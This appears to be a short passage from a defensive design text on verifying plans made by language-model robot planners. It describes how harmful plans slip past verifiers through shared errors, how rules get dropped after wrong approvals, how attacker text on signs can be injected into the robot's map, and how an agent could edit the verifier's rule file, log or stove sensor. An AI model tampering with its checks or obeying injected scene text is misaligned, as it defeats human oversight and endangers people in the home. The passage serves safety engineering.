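| Action model | a reviewed file | Open gets an invented effect that turns off the stove |
| Goal and permissions | the user's authenticated request | a notice changes the destination |

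A planner can get a harmful plan past the verifier without being malicious. If it wrongly concludes that the stove is off and also writes the verifier's state, the plan and the check contain the same mistake. VeriPlan has this weakness because GPT-4 both writes the plan and translates it for the model checker.

Explanations can also pass a mistake from one part of a system to another. In RuleGraph, the planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but the judge doesn't receive the explanation and evaluates only the plan's steps. The model that writes the rules doesn't receive the instruction either, but a later stage does, and it drops rules that would make an approved part of the task impossible. If that approval is wrong, the system may drop the rule that would have blocked the harm.

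Even if the rule writer never sees the request, an attacker's words can still reach it through the map if the robot copies text there from signs or labels. The robot should therefore name objects in the map from a fixed list and store any text from the scene separately, as an observation with no authority.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the verifier's inputs. An agent with access to a terminal could edit the rule file or the log, perhaps while trying to fix an error. The verifier should run under a separate account whose files the agent can't write to, and a kitchen robot should have no command that switches off the stove sensor.
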